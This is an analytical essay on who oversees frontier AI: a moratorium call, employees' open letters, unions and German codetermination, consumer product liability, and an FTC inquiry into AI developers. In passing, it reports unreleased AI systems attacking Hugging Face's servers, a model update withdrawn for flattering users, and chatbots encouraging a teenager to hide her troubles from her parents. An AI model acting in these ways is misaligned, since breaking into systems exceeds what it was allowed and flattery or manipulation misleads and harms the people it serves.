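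They gave two kinds of grounds. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, which cites experts' warnings of an existential threat and then lists harms already under way: mass fraud, surveillance, AI weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. The signatories also argued that voluntary commitments had failed, because companies went back to racing after each warning. They wanted governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models, and investors to stop paying for them, until five conditions were met:

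- independent assessment of models before release, against international standards for both safety and human rights, with working means of containment and shutdown
- disclosure of spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- a duty to prevent human-rights and environmental harm, backed by civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives
- a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it
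- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

The fourth condition could have come from a catastrophic-risk organisation, whereas in 2023 the critics of Bletchley had treated catastrophic risk as a distraction. The two lists of signatories differ, so this doesn't show that any particular group had changed its mind, but the position had become respectable among human-rights organisations. On 30 September the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

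The call's weak point is its definition of frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm". California's SB 53 instead uses a threshold of computing power, which a regulator can measure. Under the moratorium's definition, a modest model that screens millions of job applicants might count as frontier AI, which may be what some signatories wanted. Every developer would also argue that its own model was harmless, and the statement names no body that could decide the question before the moratorium began.

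### Four letters with few shared signatures

The moratorium call was one of many public statements in the second half of 2026. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four others. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of the four, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

| Letter | Who issued it | Signatures | Main emphasis |
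|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,386 | Being able to slow the race |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 | Terms for outside evaluators |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | Researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, two American think tanks | 141 | Evaluation that countries can compare |
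| *Centering Human Rights* (October) | A project co-led by the Global Network Initiative and an Indian research centre | 84, mostly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and similar regions | Rights, inequality and inclusion |

The signatories of all four letters worry about how fast AI is advancing and want independent oversight. Three of the letters also call for shared standards. The four letters differ in what the oversight is for. The company employees are mainly concerned with competition that stops anyone from slowing down. Two letters concentrate on how to test models properly. *Centering Human Rights* connects the speed of development to existing inequalities and to regulators who can't keep up, and it addresses everyone involved in AI rather than one government.

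Pielemeier finds relatively few people who signed more than one letter, which he sees as a sign that the field lacks coordination. He may be right, but his own project exists to provide coordination, so he has an interest in finding it lacking. The overlap is also low partly because *Pacing the Frontier* is a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, which most human-rights lawyers could not have signed even if they agreed with it. The separation between the evaluators' letter and the human-rights letter is stronger evidence of poor coordination, because both drew signatories from academia and civil society.

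Signature counts are also a poor guide to who should hold seats, because about three quarters of the signatures on the four letters came from employees of AI companies.

### A model that passes its safety tests and screens out women

Suppose evaluators test a new model and find that it gives no dangerous help with pathogens or hacking. The developer releases it, and a retailer uses it to screen 10,000 equally qualified applicants for warehouse jobs, half men and half women. The model shortlists 1,000 men and 700 women. Women are chosen at 70 per cent of the men's rate, below the 80 per cent threshold that American agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination.

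Suppose a civil-rights group hears from several women rejected by a retailer that screens job applications with an AI model. The group buys access to the model and submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the first name. The model ranks the man higher in 510 pairs and the woman higher in 490, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group might wrongly conclude that the model is fair, because its test gave both applicants in each pair the same work history. It would need the retailer's records to discover that the model marks down anyone with a career break, and that more women than men in the retailer's pool have taken one to look after children.

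Other overseers would ask different questions about the same model.

| Overseer | What it would test | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk evaluator | Whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network | The model before release, including a version without safeguards |
| Civil-rights group | Whether equally qualified people have the same chance of being shortlisted | The released model and the retailer's records |
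| Union | Whether workers knew about the tool and a person can overturn its decisions | Members' accounts and the retailer's policies |
| Consumer advocate | Whether the seller promised fair screening and delivered it | Advertisements, contracts and complaints |
| Scientific panel | How common the problem is across employers | Published studies and pooled data |
| Citizens' panel | Whether employers should use such tools at all | Time and a balanced briefing |

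The evaluators in this example did their job properly, but the developer can truthfully say that its model passed independent safety tests, and the retailer may take this as a general assurance. SB 53 would not help the women, because it covers only catastrophic risk. Ordinary discrimination law might help them, but they would first have to learn that a model had rejected them.

### Money, access and attention

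In this case, the catastrophic-risk evaluator and the civil-rights group barely compete for access, because the evaluator needs the model before release and the civil-rights group mostly needs the retailer's files. They would compete if both wanted to test the model before release and the developer allowed only two weeks for testing, or if the developer had room for only one more outside team.

Whether AI safety and civil-rights groups compete for money depends on the donor. Someone who gave to METR because they feared losing control of AI might not have given the same sum to an employment-rights clinic, but a general foundation with a fixed AI budget has to choose between the two causes. Some funders now support both. The steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, includes the Future of Life Institute and Omidyar, a philanthropic group. This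 makes competition for grants less likely but gives a few funders influence over both camps.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who had read dramatic warnings about the future remained highly concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses this result to argue that claims of distraction should generally be presumed false.

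The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that a reader can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either. But a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, a legislature can pass only so many bills, and journalists have limited space. Progress' *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit* cites an analysis of about 1,000 articles on AI in which none of the 25 most-quoted people or organisations came from civil society. Companies filled most of that space, so both camps may have lost more of it to the industry than to each other.

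### Where the remedies clash, and where they need the same powers

The more serious conflict is over remedies. Many people who fear catastrophic misuse want developers to keep the most capable models' parameters private, since anyone who can download a model can strip out its safeguards. Fight for the Future wants to protect open-source models, partly because closed ones leave power with a few companies. Kak raised a related concern at Bletchley about the few firms that control chips, cloud computing and data. Strict licensing might make an attack less likely but also make those firms harder to challenge.

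Surveillance is another example. To catch a user trying to build a weapon, a developer has to monitor what its users write. A civil-liberties group would ask how long the company keeps those records and whether the police can see them. More money or a longer agenda would not remove this disagreement, and somebody would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much protection.

The case for cooperation is that both camps need much the same powers. Whether the worry is a pathogen or a biased hiring shortlist, an overseer needs access to the company's own test results, freedom to publish findings the company dislikes, protection from retaliation, and a regulator that can order a change. Kak asked in 2023 whether evaluators had independence, access and legal protection, and the AI Evaluator Forum asked for similar things in 2026. The attendees at Bletchley argued that enforcing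 rules against today's harms would build the institutions needed for later ones. Though incomplete, this argument seems right, because a regulator that has never made a company hand over its hiring data will probably struggle to obtain evidence about a dangerous model.

Shared powers still leave open who decides how to use them. Suppose a new inspectorate can enter any frontier developer but has time for only ten investigations a year. If a board with a majority focused on catastrophic risk chooses all ten, it may never examine a hiring tool, and it could defend every choice by citing the number of lives at stake. Letting each camp start a few investigations would prevent this without giving either a veto. The civil-rights groups would then need enough technical staff to use their share well, and the catastrophic-risk groups would have to accept that some inspectors would be examining hiring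 tools while a more powerful model was in training.

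## Unions, laboratory employees and seats on company boards

People who call for "worker voice" in AI oversight often fail to distinguish the staff of frontier developers from the far larger number of people whose jobs the models change. A model that learns to settle customer complaints makes an engineer's shares in the developer more valuable and may eliminate a call-centre worker's job. An engineer elected to the board by her colleagues would have no authority to speak for call-centre workers, and their union has no way of knowing what a model did in the developer's latest tests.

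### The employees' letter of July 2026

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on its first day, 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

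The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that evening and counted 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026), and later rose to 1,386. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed on the first evening. Employees had not voted to authorise the signatories to speak for them.

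The letter is also weak evidence that employees would stand up to their employers. The Decoder reports that two outside organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. But Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. Signing a letter that your employer supports takes little courage. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, though some may have wanted to hide them from the public rather than from their managers.

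Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, complained that the text understated the danger. Mowshowitz partly agrees but thinks it had to be vague to attract so many signatures. The vagueness also hid a disagreement among the signatories. One from OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive, while another said they did not favour stopping. A director elected by these signatories would know that they wanted a way to slow AI development, but not when they wanted it used.

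In early September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the developers to pace development together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei then published an essay urging companies to slow down. Other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in a second essay, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. None of this amounts to the international effort the employees asked for. It is also hard to tell how much of it the letter caused, because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many of the same people.

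### What employees know and what they could lose

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic argued for listening to staff in an open letter of June 2024. They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", The Hill reported. An outside evaluator may spend six weeks on one agreed subject, while an engineer who has worked at the company for three years knows which test results surprised her managers and which warnings they ignored.

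She also has more to lose. Suppose she holds $3 million of her employer's shares, and news of a failed safety test would cut the price by 20 per cent. Speaking up would cost her $600,000 even if she kept her job. Anthropic does not let its outside evaluators hold its shares, but it cannot apply that rule to employees it pays partly in shares.

Contracts can add to the pressure on employees not to criticise their company. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise it. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many DeepMind employees have signed a similar clause as a condition of employment. One employee said that even if a court would not enforce the clause,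 its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, made the clause public when she left in October 2026. The clause bars criticism for life, and DeepMind is considering amending it, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori resigned over Google's current military contracts rather than fear of a future catastrophe.

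California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. British law overrides a contract that would stop a worker from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a threat to health and safety. An employee who objects to a military contract only on moral grounds may have no protection in either place.

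Employees who act together are less likely to be dismissed, since a company can hardly sack several hundred researchers at once. Acting together also lets staff at rival companies learn where the others stand. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees gave this second reason for their joint letter on military AI earlier in 2026, in which they accused officials of trying to divide the companies (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the text). A union tries to win employees a continuing right to be heard, which a letter does not give them.

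### Union organising at DeepMind, Google and Meta

In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind's London office voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the CWU and a second union, Unite. The 98 per cent counted only existing CWU members (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). There had been no vote among all of the roughly 1,000 people the unions wanted to represent.

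The members wanted Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also asked the company to create an independent ethics body, let them refuse work on moral grounds, and restore a pledge, dropped in February 2025, against using AI for weapons and surveillance. One researcher hoped for a place in the company's AI reviews, "or even on the Alphabet board" of Google's parent company.

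Google declined in May to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining on pay, hours and holiday, but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* welcomed the offer. By 1 December a ballot of 1,200 staff was approaching, in which the unions need only a majority of the votes cast. If half the staff vote, 301 people could authorise the unions to represent all 1,200. That is a modest mandate, but METR and the AI Now Institute have no mandate from a ballot at all.

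Winning the ballot might not get the unions what they most want, a say over which contracts DeepMind takes. Steinhorn, whose article is openly sympathetic to the unions, reports DeepMind's argument that staff can negotiate over matters like hours and holiday pay but not over contracts. DeepMind has a point, since British law compels a reluctant employer to bargain only on pay, hours and holiday. The unions would have to win anything further through pressure. They have some leverage because experienced AI researchers are scarce, and Liguori argues that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned.

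A third union, Prospect, has started from a weaker position. It signed agreements to recruit at Meta's British offices, which have about 5,000 staff, and then at Google's, which have more than 7,000. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that the Google deal came just after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect hopes to win recognition and a say in how Google introduces AI. Organisers in the United States are further behind. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere.

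The causes Google employees have supported give some hint of what a union of AI workers would put first. By July 2026, more than 4,500 had signed a petition for job protection, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). More than 600 had opposed the Pentagon deal that spring, and 191 signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. The comparison is rough because *Pacing the Frontier* was aimed at people who work on frontier AI. Still, a representative elected by all of Google's staff would probably spend more time on redundancy terms than on the risk of losing control of AI models.

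Some academics want to connect the two subjects. A conference at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November was about worker voice inside frontier laboratories. Democratic Intelligence (2026), in *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition*, lists institutes at Oxford and Harvard as convenors and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, as host. The programme put John Chadfield, the CWU's officer for technology workers, alongside Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and scheduled a public pledge for the close, with Spain's labour minister among the speakers. Unions had a place there, unlike at Bletchley, but the organisers chose whom to invite, so a pledge made there could not commit any laboratory's staff.

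### What union federations have asked for and won

Outside the laboratories, unions have mostly tried to control how employers use AI. In April 2024, Britain's TUC published a draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. It would require employers to assess the risks of AI systems that make important decisions about staff and to consult workers before using them. It would also let workers ask a human to review a decision. Parliament has not enacted it. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, went a little further in October 2025, when it published principles that also called for workers to have a voice in AI research and development. The AFL-CIO's technology institute and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

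Unions have had more success in contract negotiations than in legislatures. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios cannot make them use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Actors, who also struck, won rights to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of them. These agreements bind studios but not AI developers, so OpenAI could train a better scriptwriting model without breaking either of them.

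Partnerships involve developers directly but give unions less power. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed with the AFL-CIO to share information about AI trends, gather workers' views on its products and stay neutral when certain unions organise its staff. The AFL-CIO got no vote on what Microsoft builds. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers may benefit from the training, but a union that takes a developer's money would have to justify holding a seat overseeing that developer.

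Two weeks after signing SB 53, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

Unions do well as representatives on authorisation and accountability because paying members choose the leaders, though in federations they usually do so through delegates. Unions also know things that laboratory tests cannot show, such as how a scheduling system treats a nurse who cannot work nights. But their coverage is limited, since nine out of ten American workers do not belong to a union, and the office workers whose tasks language models do best are among the least unionised.

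People without jobs have even less of a say. Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle its claims, and the union's 500 members vote to agree on condition that none of them is dismissed. The insurer keeps its word but cancels the 200 jobs it would have offered over the next few years to school-leavers, who had no vote on the deal. A union focused on jobs might also have little to say about a model that can help design a pathogen but threatens nobody's employment.

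### German codetermination, vote by vote

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some members of their company's board. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. Employees elect some of the supervisory board's members, and the number they elect depends on the size of the company's German workforce.

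| Employees in Germany | Supervisory board seats | Seats for employees |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | No general requirement | None |
| 501 to 2,000 | Varies | One third |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 12 | 6 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 16 | 8 |
| More than 20,000 | 20 | 10 |

Coal and steel companies follow older, stricter rules. Some small companies founded before August 1994 must still give employees a third of the seats. On a board of 20, trade unions nominate three of the ten employee members. The other seven work for the company, and at least one must be a senior manager.

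Suppose such a board has to decide whether to delay the release of a new model, and all ten employee members vote for the delay while all ten shareholder members vote against it. The board can vote again on the same question. If it ties again, the chair gets a second vote, and the shareholders win 11 to 10. The chair is almost always on their side because the shareholder members choose the chair when the board cannot elect one by a two-thirds majority.

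The employees would win by 11 to 9 if one shareholder member joined them. If the senior manager in their own group voted with the shareholders, they would lose 11 to 9, and the chair would not need to use the extra vote. Like the workers at the ILO, the employees can win only with help from another group, but they need just one of its members.

Employee members can vote on a model's release only if the supervisory board has put such decisions on the list of those that need its consent. Otherwise, managers decide. If the board refuses consent, the managers can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule it with three quarters of the votes cast. Employee members must also keep the company's secrets. One who learned in a meeting that a model had failed a safety test could argue and vote, but could not tell the public.

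### What studies of employee directors have found

Companies with employee directors tend to be large and old, so simply comparing them with other companies is a poor way to measure the directors' effect. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Germany used to require most stock corporations, however small, to give employees a third of board seats. A reform exempted companies founded after 10 August 1994 with fewer than 500 employees, but older companies still had to comply. The paper compares companies founded shortly before that date with those founded shortly after it. As a check, it makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

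The study found that companies with employee directors built up more capital and outsourced less of their work. Their workers did not receive higher wages for comparable jobs, and there was no clear change in profitability. These results contradict critics of codetermination, who had predicted that workers would use their seats to raise wages and that owners would stop investing.

Evidence from the Nordic countries also points to small effects. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on a board or an advisory council. They report slightly higher productivity and at most small improvements in job quality. In Norway, Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that companies with employee directors pay more, but mainly because they are larger and more unionised. Employees may gain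 more where they hold half the seats. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) found that skilled workers in German companies with such boards were better protected against lay-offs when their industry declined, and accepted wages about 3.3 per cent lower in return.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer review this research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and conclude that the effects on workers and companies are zero or slightly positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. Many of these countries also had strong informal ties between workers and managers before any law required them.

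These studies weaken the objection that a few elected directors would ruin an AI company, but none measured whether employee directors stopped a dangerous product. The investment result could worry people who want development to slow down, since employee directors at a frontier developer might vote for another data centre. A large share of the seats also doesn't guarantee that employee representatives find out about wrongdoing. They held ten of the 20 seats at Volkswagen in 2015, when American regulators revealed that its diesel cars carried software to cheat emissions tests.

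The nearest thing to a test of employee influence over a frontier developer's board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, though they also cared about their colleagues and their work. If employees had elected half the board, it probably could not have dismissed Altman. Whether that would have been good or bad for safety depends on whether the directors were right about him, but it would have made it harder for the board to act as a check on the chief executive.

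### Whether such a law would reach American companies

German codetermination applies to companies formed under German law. If OpenAI's German subsidiary grew beyond 500 employees, its employees could elect a third of a supervisory board for the subsidiary, but the parent company in San Francisco would still decide whether to release a model. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to the make-up of its board. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, so California, where both have their headquarters, could not easily require them to have employee directors.

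Congress could require AI developers to give employees board seats. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have let employees elect at least 40 per cent of the directors of American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, but it never passed. If Congress copied the German thresholds and counted all staff, Anthropic would have a board of 12 with six employee seats, based on the LinkedIn figure of 5,567 people that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI, with 10,473 people by the same count, would just qualify for a board of 16 with eight employee seats.

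The companies could also let staff elect directors without a new law. Delaware allows a company to create a class of shares whose holders elect particular directors, and Anthropic already uses such shares to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of its board. Anthropic could give its staff the same right if its shareholders agreed.

Either route would give the vote to people who build the models, but the call-centre worker would gain more from rights at her own employer. German employees can also elect a works council, a separate body that negotiates with managers over daily working life. The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. The council can therefore hold up software that would listen to her calls, although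 it has no right to question the company that trained the model.

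## Consumer advocates and the treatment of AI as a product

Consumer advocates treat an AI model as a product, like a car or a cot. They want the company that trained it to pay for the harm it causes and to withdraw it if it is dangerous. They care less about how the company governs itself.

### What the maker of a product answers for

In much of American law, a product's design is defective if the maker could have avoided the danger at a reasonable cost. The maker must also warn buyers about dangers they would not notice and allow for misuse it can foresee. A ladder company, for example, must expect some people to stand on the top step. If a danger emerges only after the ladders are sold, the company may have to warn the owners or recall the ladders.

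These duties apply fairly naturally to chatbots. Suppose a 15-year-old who has lied about her age confides in a chatbot every night. If the chatbot encourages her to hide her troubles from her parents, and the developer could have trained it not to at little expense, the design is defective. Children lying about their age is a highly foreseeable form of misuse. The developer may also have failed to warn her parents, and if it has seen hundreds of similar conversations and left the model running, it has failed in its duty to withdraw the product. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, began a study of companion chatbots that covered much the same issues, asking how companies tested the chatbots' safety, limited children's use of them, and told users and parents about the risks.

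Withdrawing a model can be much easier than recalling a car, because users don't have to bring anything in for repair. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot withdraw the model this way, because it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a bereaved mother pursue a product-liability claim against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over defects in the app but not over ideas expressed in it. The European Union's revised product-liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI.

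Foreseeable misuse is hard to define for a product that can do almost any task involving words. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. A year later, under a new administration, it cancelled the order on the grounds that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). Kitchen knives also have both, but the seller usually doesn't know what a customer plans to do with one. A developer whose model processes each request has a better chance of preventing misuse, so it seems fair to expect more of the developer, even though this would leave users with somewhat less privacy.

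### Injuries that someone can count

Product safety works best when injuries happen to customers and are frequent enough to be counted. Fisher-Price began selling an inclined infant sleeper, the Rock 'n Play, in 2009. In April 2019 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, linked it to at least 32 infant deaths, and within days the company recalled about 4.7 million sleepers. Consumer Reports could count the deaths only because the federal product-safety agency had sent it unredacted data by mistake.

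Chatbots can cause injuries of this kind. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT, according to EPIC (2026), an American privacy group. False advertising is even easier to treat as a product fault. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had promised customers a "robot lawyer" (MLex, 2026). Unsafe advice can also be treated as a product fault, because a tester who hears that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine can ask it the same question and record the answer.

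A model that a developer uses only internally, though, has no buyers to complain about it. OpenAI had not released the systems that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and Hugging Face was not a customer for them. People harmed by someone else's use of a released model have somewhat better protection. American courts let a pedestrian sue the maker of a car whose brakes failed, and they might let a person sue a chatbot's developer over a physical injury caused by its advice to somebody else. Women rejected by a retailer's job-screening tool would find it harder to sue, because they have lost a job rather than suffered a physical injury, and the retailer that pays for the tool may be happy with it.

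Rare disasters are the hardest case. When no events occur in n trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence only that the risk per trial is below about 3/n. A model that has run for 1,000 days without a disaster could therefore still have a daily risk of about 3 in 1,000, or roughly one disaster a year. The record is even less reassuring if the developer replaces the model every few months, since most of those days then concern older models. Regulators of drugs and aircraft require manufacturers to show that a product is safe before selling it. But that shifts the work from consumer groups, who are good at spotting patterns in complaints, to specialists who can test for failures that have not happened yet.

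### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September 2026 the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The inquiry had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue. Each runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make executives testify (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

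The request for marketing materials suggests how the agency could bring a consumer case over a hacking incident. It can act against deceptive conduct, which misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It can also act against unfair conduct, which causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An unreleased model's break-in to another company's servers may not meet either definition. But a developer might have deceived paying customers if it told them its systems were under control despite contrary evidence in its own incident logs. The agency could then sue over that claim and use the attack as evidence that it was false.

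Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, seems willing to go further. He has suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable for any hacks that result, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Such liability would help victims who had bought nothing from the developers. His suggestion contrasts with his argument to Congress in April that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator", reported in Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026).

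No consumer group appears in Curi's, Reuters' or the Associated Press's accounts of the inquiry. Part of the reason is that, although anyone can send the FTC a complaint, the agency keeps subpoenaed documents confidential and negotiates any settlement itself, and private groups cannot sue under the FTC Act. A consumer group therefore has none of the three powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted it to have. In July 2026 the FTC asked consumers for their views on a separate matter, a proposal to treat undisclosed ideological bias in AI systems as deception.

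METR is part of the FTC's inquiry, though hardly as a partner. Reuters names it among the organisations from which the FTC will demand information, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR itself as under investigation. A demand need not imply suspicion, because the agency can send one to anyone who holds relevant documents, and METR has seen more of the companies' internal systems than almost any other outsider. Still, a developer that expects the government to subpoena its evaluators' notes has a reason to show the evaluators less.

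Ferguson now co-chairs the administration's AI task force, which raises a bigger doubt about independence. He attended the White House signing of the companies' voluntary safety accord, made the investigation public the next morning, and joined the task force days later. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that the task force manages the government's relationship with the companies Ferguson is investigating. Austin also fears that the administration could use the threat of enforcement to keep those companies moving fast, and cites an FTC official who said of superintelligence, "We need to win this SI race absolutely".

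Ferguson has not visibly been lenient with anyone, and the subpoenas went out after he joined the task force. But he has harder decisions ahead. If the documents showed that a developer had misled customers about a security flaw, and a lawsuit would delay a model that the task force wanted released ahead of a Chinese rival, he would have to weigh the case against a goal he is also responsible for. Commissioners from the other party might once have objected in public, but President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democrats in March 2025. The FTC (2026) called itself the "Trump-Vance FTC" in its 2026 testimony to the Senate.

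State officials provide a partial check. Curi reports that on the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and none of them answers to the president.

### A ballot measure with two sponsors

In California, the consumer group Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, helped write the rules with OpenAI as its partner. In 2025 it sponsored Assembly Bill 1064, which would have made companies meet safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October, and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*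 (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

Common Sense then tried to put similar rules directly to voters. OpenAI answered with a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Under both texts, whichever measure won more votes would take effect, CalMatters (2026) reports. On 9 January 2026, three months after the veto, the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. As described by Common Sense Media (2026), it would have required AI companies to:

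- work out which users are under 18 and apply protective settings to them
- stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent, simulating romance with them or posing as human
- give parents controls, and alerts if a child shows signs of self-harm
- end advertising aimed at children, and the sale of their data without a parent's consent
- assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits, with the state attorney general able to investigate and seek penalties

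Common Sense dropped two of its original proposals, one to ban smartphones in schools and one to keep minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

Two other groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to legislators that the measure covered only "severe harms" and ignored emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. John Bennett of CITED complained that Common Sense had negotiated without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying alongside it. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the state's existing chatbot law, called the deal a breakthrough but told CalMatters that legislative hearings would give the public more of a say.

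More than two dozen organisations wrote to OpenAI in March, asking it to withdraw the AI ballot measure. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* sets out their legal objections. Families could not have brought claims under the measure, and its wording on encrypted content might have kept a dead child's chat logs out of court. Once voters had approved it, legislators would have needed a two-thirds majority to change it.

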